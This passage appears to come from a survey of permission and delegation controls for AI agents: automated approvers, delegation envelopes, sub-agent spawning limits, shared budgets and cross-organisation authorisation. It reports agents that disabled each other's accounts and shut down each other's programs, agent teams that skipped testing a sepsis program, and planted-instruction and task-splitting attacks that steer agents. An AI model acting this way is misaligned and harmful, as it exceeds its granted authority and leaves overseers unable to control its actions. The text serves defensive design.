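The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer's quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, which removes most of the wrong blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in order to reduce interruptions.

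The 81% figure matters most for elevation, because requests for more permission often arise when nobody is sure what the existing grant covers. But Ji and colleagues ran their test in April, before Anthropic made improvements, and an ordinary working day contains far fewer ambiguous requests than their test did.

Wu and colleagues argue that approvers miss many harmful commands because they can't see the commands' effects. The same command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that it calls. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives a separate model a short report of the effects, and keeps or reverses them according to that model's decision. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of runs with no approver, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. On tasks with harmful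 code hidden inside a tool, the figures were 71.6%, 62.7% and 7.8%. The auto mode runs used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they test auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own version of it.

Caper cannot reverse effects that leave the isolated copy, such as payments. For purchases, the nearest equivalent is a binding quotation or an order on hold, which shows the approver the exact cost before any money is spent.

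These results support using an automated approver for orders already within the director's limit, where the realistic alternative is a tired employee. They give little support for letting the approver raise that limit. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working systems.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb propose reducing the number of approvals an agent needs by using a *delegation envelope*, a set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks for approval at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must either pass the decision to someone with authority or drop the action.

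An action is inside the envelope only if it matches what the user asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. In one example, an employee's meeting has moved and an agent has to rebook the trip. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must also use the current travel policy and prices less than 15 minutes old. If the increase is close to $200, it asks first. It may not exceed that limit or change an international trip without approval.

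Some of the tests call for judgement, so a second version of the envelope uses probabilities. The agent may take action *a* if

Pr(all four tests hold) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Correcting a typing error might require little confidence and sending a contract a great deal. But somebody has to estimate the probability. If the agent does it, an overconfident agent enlarges its own envelope, which is self-approval in another form. The company should therefore use fixed tests wherever it can, as with a spending limit, and leave the remaining estimates to a separate approver.

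Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps an agent is allowed to take individually can be forbidden in combination, so the envelope needs rules for whole sequences. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test the envelope in a working system.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The second design is stricter about changes during a task. Silverlock describes it for Cloudflare in *The Agent Access Model*. Cloudflare sells network and security services and would benefit if companies put such controls in their networks. The article presents an architecture and a worked example but no measurements.

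When a task starts, the system sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. An action falls under the ceiling only if it is allowed by an approved template for that kind of task, by the authority of both the person and the agent service involved, and by the resource owner's rules. Nothing can raise the ceiling while the task is running. A person may approve a risky action under the ceiling, but the approval must name a fixed resource, scope and lifetime.

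The agent's authority can also shrink as it works, through a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers every night. As soon as the agent fetches the report, and before the model sees the contents, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to support. When the agent tries to do so, the system refuses, although it would have allowed the same action when the task began. No approver can restore the access during the task, so someone has to authorise a new task, which starts in a fresh environment.

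With an envelope, an agent that has read a supplier's messages all morning can receive a higher limit and continue working. Under Cloudflare's model, the higher limit goes to a new task, and what the agent read in the old task doesn't carry over automatically. This protects better against planted instructions, but it means repeating work, and a ratchet with crude rules will also block harmless actions. The model also depends on every action passing through its checks, and Silverlock leaves open how to handle an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

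### A request for $3,500

Suppose the office printer breaks, and by Friday Dana needs a replacement that prints on large sheets. The purchasing agent finds one for $3,500 from an approved supplier. The director's policy counts printers as office supplies, so only the price is a problem.

The agent first looks for a plan within its grant. A $1,900 printer is below the limit but cannot handle large sheets. The supplier offers to split the invoice for the large-sheet printer into two orders of $1,750, each below the limit, or to rent it out for $250 a month over two years. Splitting the invoice is the kind of sequence that Armesto and Kolb's combined rules should forbid, and the rental would commit the company to paying $6,000. A permission system that checks only single payments would allow both, so the company needs a rule that adds up related payments.

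Next, the agent works out the smallest increase in permission that would allow the order. The agents have spent $4,200 this month, and the printer would bring the total to $7,700, so the $10,000 limit can stay. Raising Dana's limit per order would not be enough, because the ordering agents have lower limits of their own. The simplest change is a temporary link from the director to the purchasing agent for one order of this model from this supplier, at no more than $3,500 including delivery, by Friday at 5 p.m. The purchasing agent has already divided the whole monthly budget between the ordering agents, so it also cuts their unspent shares by a total of $3,500. This cut needs no approval because it only narrows their grants.

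Dana confirms that she needs the printer, and the permission system sends the request to the director, since an automated approver with a $2,500 limit could not decide it. The director sees the supplier's quotation, the account to be paid, and the cheaper printer with the reason for rejecting it. A director who refuses the request should specify whether the refusal covers only this model or any printer above $2,000. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, since an agent that cannot tell which was rejected may submit a similar request.

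The director approves. The supplier's agent then writes that the office has "already agreed" to a $400 service plan. The purchasing agent may pass this on to Dana, but the message doesn't expand its permission, and the payment service would refuse the new total of $3,900. If the connection fails during the order, the purchasing agent tries again with the same order number, so that a supplier able to detect duplicates will not send two printers. The payment service also marks the approval as used when it reserves the money, so the agent can't use it again if it responds to the failure by creating a new order.

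Under Cloudflare's model, the director would instead authorise a separate task to buy this printer, with a spending limit of $3,500. The agent that negotiated with the supplier would never be given the higher limit.

The temporary link expires after the purchase, or at 5 p.m. on Friday if the purchasing agent hasn't bought anything by then, and the agent's limit returns to $2,000 per order. If similar requests keep arriving, the director can consider a higher standing limit for equipment. Silverlock recommends reviewing such evidence between tasks and warns that repeated refusals prove little by themselves, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

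## Deciding which agents may create other agents

An agent that cannot get a higher limit may still get more done by creating other agents. In the invented company, a third ordering agent would be convenient on busy days. The authority graph lets the purchasing agent delegate only one step further, so its ordering agents cannot create agents. But the graph doesn't limit how many ordering agents can run at once, so the purchasing agent could start three hundred without breaking a rule.

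### Creation as an action that needs permission

The company can close this gap by treating creating an agent like placing an order, which the policy has to permit and an enforcement point has to check. Creating an agent needs at least as much care as placing an order, because the agent keeps acting after it is created. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans.

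*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend themselves, defines three levels of the right to create agents. At "off", an agent cannot create any. At "drive", it can create only agents that end when the call that started them returns. At "persist", it can create agents that outlast the call. The purchasing agent would need "persist" to create ordering agent A, which works until Friday evening, but "drive" would be enough to create a helper that places a few orders and stops.

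Before creating an agent, *L3M* rereads the parent's grant and refuses any request that exceeds it, rather than trimming the request to fit. A refusal means the parent has to try again, but after a silent trim the parent might assign work that the new agent isn't permitted to do.

### What to settle before an agent starts

The permission system could require the purchasing agent to complete a record like this one before a third ordering agent, C, starts work:

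| To settle | Entry for ordering agent C |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Order stationery for new employees |
| Responsible person | Dana |
| Permissions | Order stationery from approved suppliers, up to $300 per order |
| Budget | $900 in total |
| Lifetime | Until 6 p.m. today |
| Right to create agents | None |
| Depth and number of further agents | Zero |

Agent C's record has to state its purpose so that people can judge whether its permissions are too wide. It also has to name a person, because agent C will no longer exist when a supplier disputes an invoice next month. The record sets a lifetime so that agent C's access ends even if the purchasing agent fails to revoke it. The purchasing agent needs a similar record, which might allow it to have three ordering agents at a time.

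Limits on nesting depth and on the number of agents each agent may create have to be set together. If every agent may create five others and nesting may go three layers deep, a single agent can have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants.

Three layers is a common limit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code by default allows three layers and 20 sub-agents at once. At the depth limit, the program withholds the tool for creating agents. The limit of 20 is less strict, because resumed sub-agents can push the count above it and it doesn't apply in one mode. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, also defaults to three layers, with five sub-agents in parallel. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes three layers because deeper hierarchies may be harder to coordinate efficiently, and it proposes a limit of 30 minutes for each new agent. A company concerned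 about authority as well as efficiency may want fewer layers, and the invented company needs only one below the purchasing agent.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session, because counting agents doesn't measure what they can do. The ceilings cover delegation depth, the total damage that actions could cause, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the combination of separate domains, and computing cost. Agents cannot negotiate these ceilings, which may only fall as authority passes down the delegation chain.

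### What a new agent inherits

The simplest rule is to give a new agent everything its parent has. *EffGen* does this with tools by default. The new agent never has to stop for a missing permission, but it receives permissions it doesn't need. Agent C, which only orders stationery, would inherit the purchasing agent's write access to the supplier register. A supplier's message could then mislead agent C into changing a bank account in the register. Every further agent created under this rule would also read suppliers' mail and could be misled in the same way.

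Permissions granted to a sub-agent can also extend to the agent that created it. In Claude Code, permission requests from background sub-agents appear in the user's main session. If the user grants a permission that lasts beyond the single call, it applies to the whole session, including the main agent, so a user who means to grant it to one sub-agent may grant it to all of them.

Under another rule, the parent chooses which of its rights to pass on. Windley (2026), in *Delegation as Data*, demonstrates this with OpenClaw and Cedar, a language for writing access policies. Before creating a sub-agent, the main agent writes a delegation record listing the permitted actions and any limits on file locations, commands or time. Each time the sub-agent tries to act, the enforcement point goes through these steps:

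1. It finds the delegation record for the sub-agent's session.
2. It checks that the record has not expired. Cedar does not consult a clock, so the enforcement point has to do this itself.
3. It checks that the record includes the requested action.
4. It adds the details of the record to the request.
5. It sends the request to Cedar, naming the requester as a "SubAgent", a separate type of principal from "Agent".

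Cedar then applies the company's policies, which can treat the two types differently. Only the records change when the main agent creates sub-agents, so it can delegate without being allowed to write policy. The limits hold whatever the sub-agent's prompt contains.

The weakness in Windley's demonstration is that the main agent chooses what authority to put in the record, limited only by the authority it has itself. A careless agent could copy its entire authority into every record, which would recreate the problem of full inheritance. An agent misled by a supplier's message could deliberately give a sub-agent access to the register. Windley calls the lack of further limits an intentional simplification and suggests that stricter settings may need policies on what an agent can delegate, or a person's approval.

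A third rule has an independent service issue the rights. *Bounded Agents* computes them outside the agents, as the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope set for the new agent's role:

*S*(child) = *S*(parent) ∩ *S*(role).

A misled parent cannot widen the new agent's permissions, but the service sets them based only on the role, not the specific job. If the role "ordering agent" covers all office supplies up to $2,000, agent C gets that full permission even if it only needs to buy pens. If the role is too narrow, agent C cannot finish the job. The company can write a separate role for each job, but will then have the "role explosion" that Hu and colleagues describe. A mistake in a role also affects every agent that receives it.

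The company can combine the last two rules by letting the parent propose a narrow grant and having the service reject anything outside the role. Neither rule covers an agent that is competent to do a task but doesn't know enough to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds an outside check for this case. The agent may have to consult an external verifier, a third party that examines and approves the proposed transfer. A meta-permission could let the purchasing agent pass on the right to order but never pass on access to the register, and the verifier could review any new type of sub-agent. The verifier should see the task and the requested permissions rather than rely on the parent's explanation, which may repeat whatever misled the parent.

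### Why individual limits do not cap the total

Because attenuation limits each grant separately, two ordering agents with limits of $6,000 each could together spend $12,000. If *n* agents each have a limit of ℓ, the only cap on their total is *n* × ℓ, which grows with every agent the parent creates.

Fixed shares of $6,000 and $4,000 solve this but have drawbacks. If agent A has used up its share by the 20th and agent B has $3,000 left, toner orders stop even though the company still has money. Agent C would also need a share, which would have to come from the other two.

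With a shared balance, all the agents draw on the same $10,000. Let *L* be the limit, *s* the amount already spent and *r* the amount reserved for orders in progress. The payment service accepts a new order of *a* dollars only if

*s* + *r* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and it adds *a* to *r* in the same indivisible step. When the payment goes through, the service moves the amount from *r* to *s*. If the order definitely fails, it releases the reservation.

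Suppose the agents have spent $8,500 of a shared $10,000 limit, and agents A and B submit orders for $1,500 and $500 at once. A service that checks both orders before recording either will accept both, bringing the total to $10,500. If the service reserves A's $1,500 as it checks A's order, it will refuse B's order because no money is left.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with budgets for agents' fees for using AI models. When sub-agents drew on a shared budget at the same time without a lock, they exceeded it in all 30 trials. They never did with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time change the balance. Khan also collected 63 confirmed overruns from public reports on 21 software projects. Because Khan looked only for failures, these show that overruns recur but not how common they are.

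Reserving money in advance can tie up more than is spent. The fee for a model call is unknown until the call ends, and Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. But an order has a quoted price, so the company can reserve almost exactly the right amount.

A shared balance also needs a limit on how often agents may make requests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August in which agents had to share a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

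### Orders with an unknown outcome

Retries make the reservation harder to manage. Suppose the agents have spent $7,000 of their $10,000 monthly limit and agent A reserves $1,500 for toner, but the connection fails before the supplier confirms. If the payment service releases the reservation, the agents can spend the remaining $3,000 on other things. If they do, and the supplier did receive the toner order, they will have spent $11,500 that month. If the service keeps the reservation, the agents stay within the limit but can't use the $1,500 until somebody finds out whether the supplier received the order.

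*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a cautious system that records what it is about to do and reserves the necessary budget before it contacts an outside service. If it crashes before getting an answer, it marks the outcome as unknown rather than assuming that nothing happened or simply sending the request again. It can then check the outcome if the service offers a way to look up receipts, or flag the task for attention if not.

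Sub-agents also complicate retries, because a different agent may make the second attempt. By default, *EffGen* retries a failed sub-agent up to twice. If each attempt generates a new order number, the supplier could receive three orders that look unrelated. The payment service should therefore store one order number per task, so that a replacement for agent A reuses the same number and reservation.

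### Delegating work without the right to act

Most sub-agents do not need to spend anything. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) separates delegating work from delegating the right to act. A new agent starts in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent it from causing the harm in question. It can search, draft and create further sandboxed agents, which uses only computing time. It gets the right to take an irreversible action only when a component called the governor approves that action. In the company, ten agents could compare prices while only one could place an order.

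Wang gives the whole tree of agents a shared risk budget δ, the highest acceptable probability that any of them causes a catastrophe. For each approved action, the governor deducts an amount *aᵢ* that is at least as large as the action's chance of causing one, given everything known at the time. If

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … ≤ δ,

the probability of any catastrophe is at most δ. This holds however many agents there are and even if their failures are linked. Parents may pass parts of the budget down but may not copy it. If an agent retries an action that has already reached the outside world, the governor has to approve and charge it again.

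In a simpler model from the same paper, each authorised agent creates *m* others on average, and a fraction *s* of those receive authority. Each authorised agent therefore adds *R* = *m* × *s* new ones on average. If *m* is 10 and one in twenty receives authority, *R* is 0.5, and a tree that starts with one authorised agent has an average of 1/(1 − *R*) = 2, including the first. If each has a small chance *p* of causing harm, the risk for the whole tree is about *p*/(1 − *R*), or 2*p*. If one in five receives authority, *R* is 2 and the tree may grow forever, so making each agent safer no longer brings the total risk close to zero.

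Wang supports these results with proofs and synthetic experiments, not tests on working agents. The risk budget also requires reliable values of *aᵢ*, and Wang notes that a trained monitor's score does not qualify by itself.

The multiplication model also assumes that agents fail independently, which Anthropic's experiments give reason to doubt. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. A message that misleads ordering agent A may well mislead B and C too.

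### A team of 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a much larger team write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, with dozens of agents, a specialised platform and a researcher directing the work for 11 days. In the new experiment, one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced it in 28.7 hours without the platform or the researcher. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, 47 smaller results from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route.

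Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A gateway, its only outside connection, passed requests to the model, a shared code store and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The agents also needed separate machines because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents.

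The lead split the problem and assigned the parts to helpers. It had the same tools as they did, so it had authority over their work but no wider access. This is a good model for the purchasing agent, which should be able to tell agent A to buy toner but not raise agent A's limit. The payment service would take the gateway's place, since it sees every order and can keep the shared count. However, Anthropic calls this a toy experiment, and it was an easier case. A computer can reject a faulty proof without any loss, whereas a mistaken order leaves the company and costs money.

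Another of Anthropic's August experiments gives a reason not to let agents control permissions. Three agents with administrator rights on a shared machine each had to convert the same program into a different language. None initially knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts for each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. Anthropic gave the agents conflicting instructions deliberately, but two departments could easily do so by accident. Without administrator rights, the agents could still have argued, but would have found it much harder to lock each other out.

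### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Permissions can stop a team from doing something forbidden, but they do not make anyone check the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It covered five models, typically with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

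In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, an average of at least $1,080 across all 100 patients. The results showed which goal the agents put first.

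With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot use tests of the model alone, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how the team will behave.

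Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, or fix it once they knew. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team in the sepsis task and how much of it these three behaviours statistically explain.

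| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any file. All eight could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the lead gained authority but no new technical access. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible nor having agents review each other's work closed the gap between the teams and the single agent. The safety document, written by the project manager, seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer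 more cautious. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought the teams back to the single agent's level.

The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap. A Claude model judged the transcripts, and a statistical link cannot prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, those behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also covers only Claude models.

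Other accounts give similar evidence. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *self driving codebases* that agents without assigned roles preferred small, safe changes and that none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor then separated the roles of planner, executor, worker and judge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three developers in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Where the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. Dana and Omar are in a similar position because their agents draw on the same account.

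Giving an agent a title may achieve little by itself. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, some teams had a "CEO" that assigned work to everyone else, and their games were as bad as the other teams' games. The safety lead had a more specific duty and the authority to act on it.

The company could likewise make one agent responsible for checking the ordering agents' combined purchases. That agent should be allowed to put any order on hold, but not to place orders or raise limits. If it holds an order by mistake, the purchase arrives late. Dana would still answer for the result, and she can supervise only so many agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "span of control" from management research and calls it crucial to establish how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or making too many errors.

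### Whether to create fewer agents

The company should first ask whether it needs a new agent, because each one needs a record, a grant of permissions and somebody to answer for it. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies a single agent with "skills", packages of instructions loaded when needed, frequently produced better results than a set of sub-agents, often faster and at lower cost. Many companies had copied their organisation chart by giving every department its own sub-agent. Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when one agent has too much material to keep track of, when tasks can run in parallel, or when an agent struggles to choose among its tools.

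*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a "complexity floor", below which a task is so short, certain and unimportant that delegating it takes more work than doing it. *AgentSpawn* suggests that, for programming, a sub-agent is worth creating when its task would take a single agent more than 15 minutes. A stationery order is probably too small a task to delegate.

The case for creating more agents is strongest when the work divides easily. In August, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, coordinating through a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter of the computing effort. About half of the 266 were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and within the same places the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

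Separate agents can also have separate permissions, but the company benefits little from this with its two ordering agents, which differ mainly in the products they buy. One agent could handle both categories, and the company would no longer have to divide the budget. The company would gain more by having one agent read suppliers' messages and another place orders, with only the product, price and payee passed between them. On a busy day, the purchasing agent could then add as many helpers to collect quotations as the company is willing to pay for, because none of them could spend the purchasing budget.

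## Setting trust boundaries between systems and organisations

A company creates an internal trust boundary when it separates the agents that read suppliers' messages from those that place orders, even if they all run on the same machine. A network diagram would not show this boundary, so the company needs another way to find its boundaries.

### Finding the boundaries

The company can trace an order from Dana's request to the delivery and mark every point where there is a change in who makes the policy, which system confirms identities, who owns the data, or which legal entity is responsible for the result.

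| What changes | Example in the invented company | What the receiving side has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-maker | The accounts department has its own rules for paying invoices | Whether those rules permit the payment, whatever the purchasing team agreed |
| Identity system | A delivery-booking service has its own logins | Which of the company's agents is using the login |
| Owner of the data | The personnel office holds the list of new employees | Whether the personnel office permits this use of the list |
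| Legal entity | The supplier is a separate company | All of the above, and whether the order binds the buyer |

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) defines a domain more strictly, as the principals, policies, credentials and main records that one authority can change without another's approval. A separately governed department can therefore be its own domain. A network call to another program does not create a boundary if the same authority controls both ends.

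By this test, there is no boundary between the purchasing agent and the ordering agents, because the company controls all three. But text from suppliers enters the company through the ordering agents, so the purchasing agent still needs to check what they pass on. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules while agents run, labels imported material with its source so that later checks can use it. The company should label supplier text in the same way, but its agents do not need to renegotiate their authority for every message they exchange.

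### Why permission stops at the boundary

Permission to read a record does not include permission to share it. An O'Reilly article describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's first-quarter revenue. It asks a charting agent for a graph, and the charting agent sends the figures to an outside drawing service. Each agent does only what it takes to be its job, but together they disclose the figures without anyone's approval. Permission to read the revenue should therefore specify the purpose and the permitted recipients as well as the data.

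Prohibitions do not cross a boundary automatically either. Suppose the purchasing agent may not give employees' names to suppliers. It asks a courier's agent to arrange deliveries to individual desks, and that agent, which has no such rule, passes the names on. *SARC* calls this "constraint laundering" and proposes sending the prohibition along with the task. If the receiving agent lacks the information to apply a rule, the check takes place at the last point where that information is available. For example, a supplier doesn't know what the agents have spent elsewhere, so the company has to check the director's $10,000 monthly limit before the order leaves.

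The safest approach is to let little authority cross the boundary. In another example from O'Reilly, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. The bookkeeping agent must verify that the request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent that it came from an authorised bookkeeper. However, if a planted message misleads the bookkeeping agent, the banking agent will make a payment that no payer requested. For large sums, the bank should also see the payer's authorisation.

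### Delegation within one domain and across two

The six types of delegation in *Overlaying Governance* rely on one shared set of rules. When Dana delegates the right to buy office supplies, the company's permission system defines "office supplies", stores the delegation and can trace it back to her. The supplier has its own definitions and cannot see the company's records, so it must decide whether to recognise Dana's delegation.

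Li and Xia give the example of an agent that renews a company's cloud service at an employee's request. The cloud provider can see that the request came with a valid login, but not what the employee asked for, what limits the agent has, or whether planted text changed the task. The company can send its log, but the provider would then be relying on a record that the company controls. A digital signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but a hijacked agent can sign a false statement. Li and Xia therefore want some evidence from outside the agent's control, such as the provider's own records, a way to challenge the account, or an independent assessment.

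*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a prototype in which agents pass requests along a chain. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. It failed the remaining test because it did not check whether each delegation was narrower than the one before. In a separate experiment, an authorised intermediary that held the chain's shared key could rewrite the authority and produce valid evidence for the new version. The recipient could tell that someone with the key had issued the evidence, but not that the original principal had agreed to it.

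Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists what a recipient should be able to verify without contacting the sender's organisation each time. The document is an individual's proposal to an internet standards body and has no official standing. The recipient should be able to confirm that no step in the chain widened the authority and that no intermediary changed the person on whose behalf the agents act. If *A* is what the agent may do and *E* is what that person has a right to, the recipient should permit only

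*A* ∩ *E*.

*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) separates three questions that a single login can make hard to tell apart: whether the sender holds the right key, whether it has been delegated authority, and whether a person authorised the action beforehand. An agent with the right to cancel orders for one customer, Dana, could cancel Dana's orders but not another customer's. If the delegation requires a person's approval in a form that the receiving system does not recognise, that system must refuse the request.

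The first contact between two organisations remains a problem. A recipient can obtain an unknown company's key automatically, but Reece concedes that no mechanism can remove the need to tie that key to a real company. The two sides need to do this only once, because later keys can build on the first. To check a new supplier's key, for example, a company might call the supplier on a number from an official business register.

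In some designs, the first agent would also send a score showing how confident it is that an action matches the user's wishes. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that such a score loses its meaning when it passes from one company to another. The recipient could accept it blindly, rebuild the judgement without the original conversation, or ask for the conversation, which would expose private information. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a system should not act on a trust signal it cannot assess, but they present the underlying claim, that trust cannot cross a boundary without its evidence, as a conjecture. A supplier may learn more from a long record of paid invoices than from a score.

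### Joining two sets of rules

When both companies' rules cover a purchase, they can combine the answers much as in Bonatti and colleagues' algebra. Both companies may have to agree, either one's agreement may be enough, or one company's answer may prevail on a particular matter. The table shows the results for a request to replace one brand of toner with another, where a company that gives no answer is never counted as consenting.

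| Company's rules | Supplier's rules | Both must agree | Either suffices | Company prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Permit | Forbid | Refuse | Proceed | Proceed |
| Forbid | Permit | Refuse | Proceed | Refuse |
| Silent | Permit | Refuse | Proceed | Refuse |
| Silent | Silent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Between independent companies, "either suffices" is a bad general rule, because the supplier could approve a purchase that the director had forbidden. It suits cases where any of several qualified people may decide, such as *SARC*'s example of an emergency exception that any senior clinician can authorise. For a purchase that needs the requester, a manager and the finance office, *SARC* requires all three to agree. Unanimous agreement is its default, and a designer who wants "either suffices" must declare it. If the parties and agents have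 no authority in common, the work stops.

When every party must agree, one party's mistake can block a good order. If three parties each wrongly refuse 5% of good orders, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of good orders will fail. Letting one party make the final decision avoids some of these refusals. Sempf's precedence links would give that decision to the party whose rules are most relevant, not the one with more power, so the supplier could prevail on how to ship batteries safely.

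Architecting Autonomy's *Cross-Domain Governance*, from Sempf's newsletter, points out that two organisations may both permit an interaction but on different terms. The company may permit the toner order if it arrives by Friday, while the supplier permits it with delivery in two weeks. A program that checks only whether both sides gave permission will find no conflict, so the companies also have to settle the terms.

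It also helps to distinguish a rule that forbids something from the absence of a rule. *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007) gives a policy four possible results: grant, deny, conflict and unspecified. *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, by Bruns and Huth, uses the same four values to combine policies and analyse the combined policy. The company can refuse an order when the result is conflict or unspecified, but somebody then needs to decide which rule prevails if there is a conflict, or write a rule if none exists.

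Bucci and Lu recommend that a system refuse any action it cannot establish is authorised, including during a network outage. They add that organisations should define in advance the grounds for refusing a delegation, because refusal also has consequences. A hospital might reasonably let doctors see records during an outage, but it should decide this beforehand.

### Authorization propagation

The rules so far apply to one request at a time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Krti Tallam of the company Kamiwaza AI, addresses a whole task. Tallam defines authorization propagation as the problem of keeping access limits intact while agents retrieve data, delegate work and combine results across changing boundaries. This problem, which Tallam divides into three sub-problems, would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with planted text.

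*Transitive delegation* concerns how much authority each agent in a chain receives. Besides attenuation, Tallam wants limits that an auditor can check and a way to withdraw authority at any point in the chain. Each access should require both the user and the agent to have permission.

*Aggregation inference* arises when an agent combines sources that it may read separately, as when it works out salaries from budgets and offer letters. If a function *f* turns the sources *d*₁, …, *d*ⱼ into a result

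*r* = *f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ⱼ),

permission to read every *d* does not settle whether the user may see *r*. With AI agents, *f* is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has fully specified, and the agents may choose the sources as they go.

Suppose a company plans to open an office in another city but has not announced it. One of its ordering agents asks a supplier to deliver paper to an address there. Another orders 60 sets of kitchenware for the same address, and the purchasing agent asks for both deliveries on March 1. Any supplier needs these details, and each is harmless alone, but together they reveal that about 60 people will start work in that city in March. Each agent discloses only part of this information, but the supplier receives all of it. To prevent this, the company would have to limit what any one recipient may learn in total, or use different suppliers.

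Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Tallam cites an attack that splits an apparently legitimate request into harmless sub-tasks that together break a company's rules. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, but a company can forbid known combinations and record which sources contributed to a result. One system that tracks such dependencies raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

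*Temporal validity* concerns when to check authority in a task that takes hours or days. For purchases, the company already needs a check before each order. The choice is less obvious for data retrieval, and Tallam treats it as a matter of policy. Checking at every access may stop the task halfway, while checking only before delivery keeps a forbidden result from the user but may waste the agents' work.

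Tallam's example of a company takeover involves all three sub-problems. An analyst asks for a summary of debts that could affect the price. The retrieval agent can read the shared files but not a restricted memo about a possible large debt. The system may give the analyst a partial summary but must not present it as complete. If it did, the buyer could pay too much even though the access check had correctly protected the memo.

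From these problems Tallam derives seven requirements:

1. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions.
2. Every delegation is explicit, limited and open to audit.
3. The system checks authority each time an agent retrieves data.
4. Policies can restrict combinations of sources, and the system enforces them before it delivers a result.
5. One self-contained record covers the authorisation history of the whole task.
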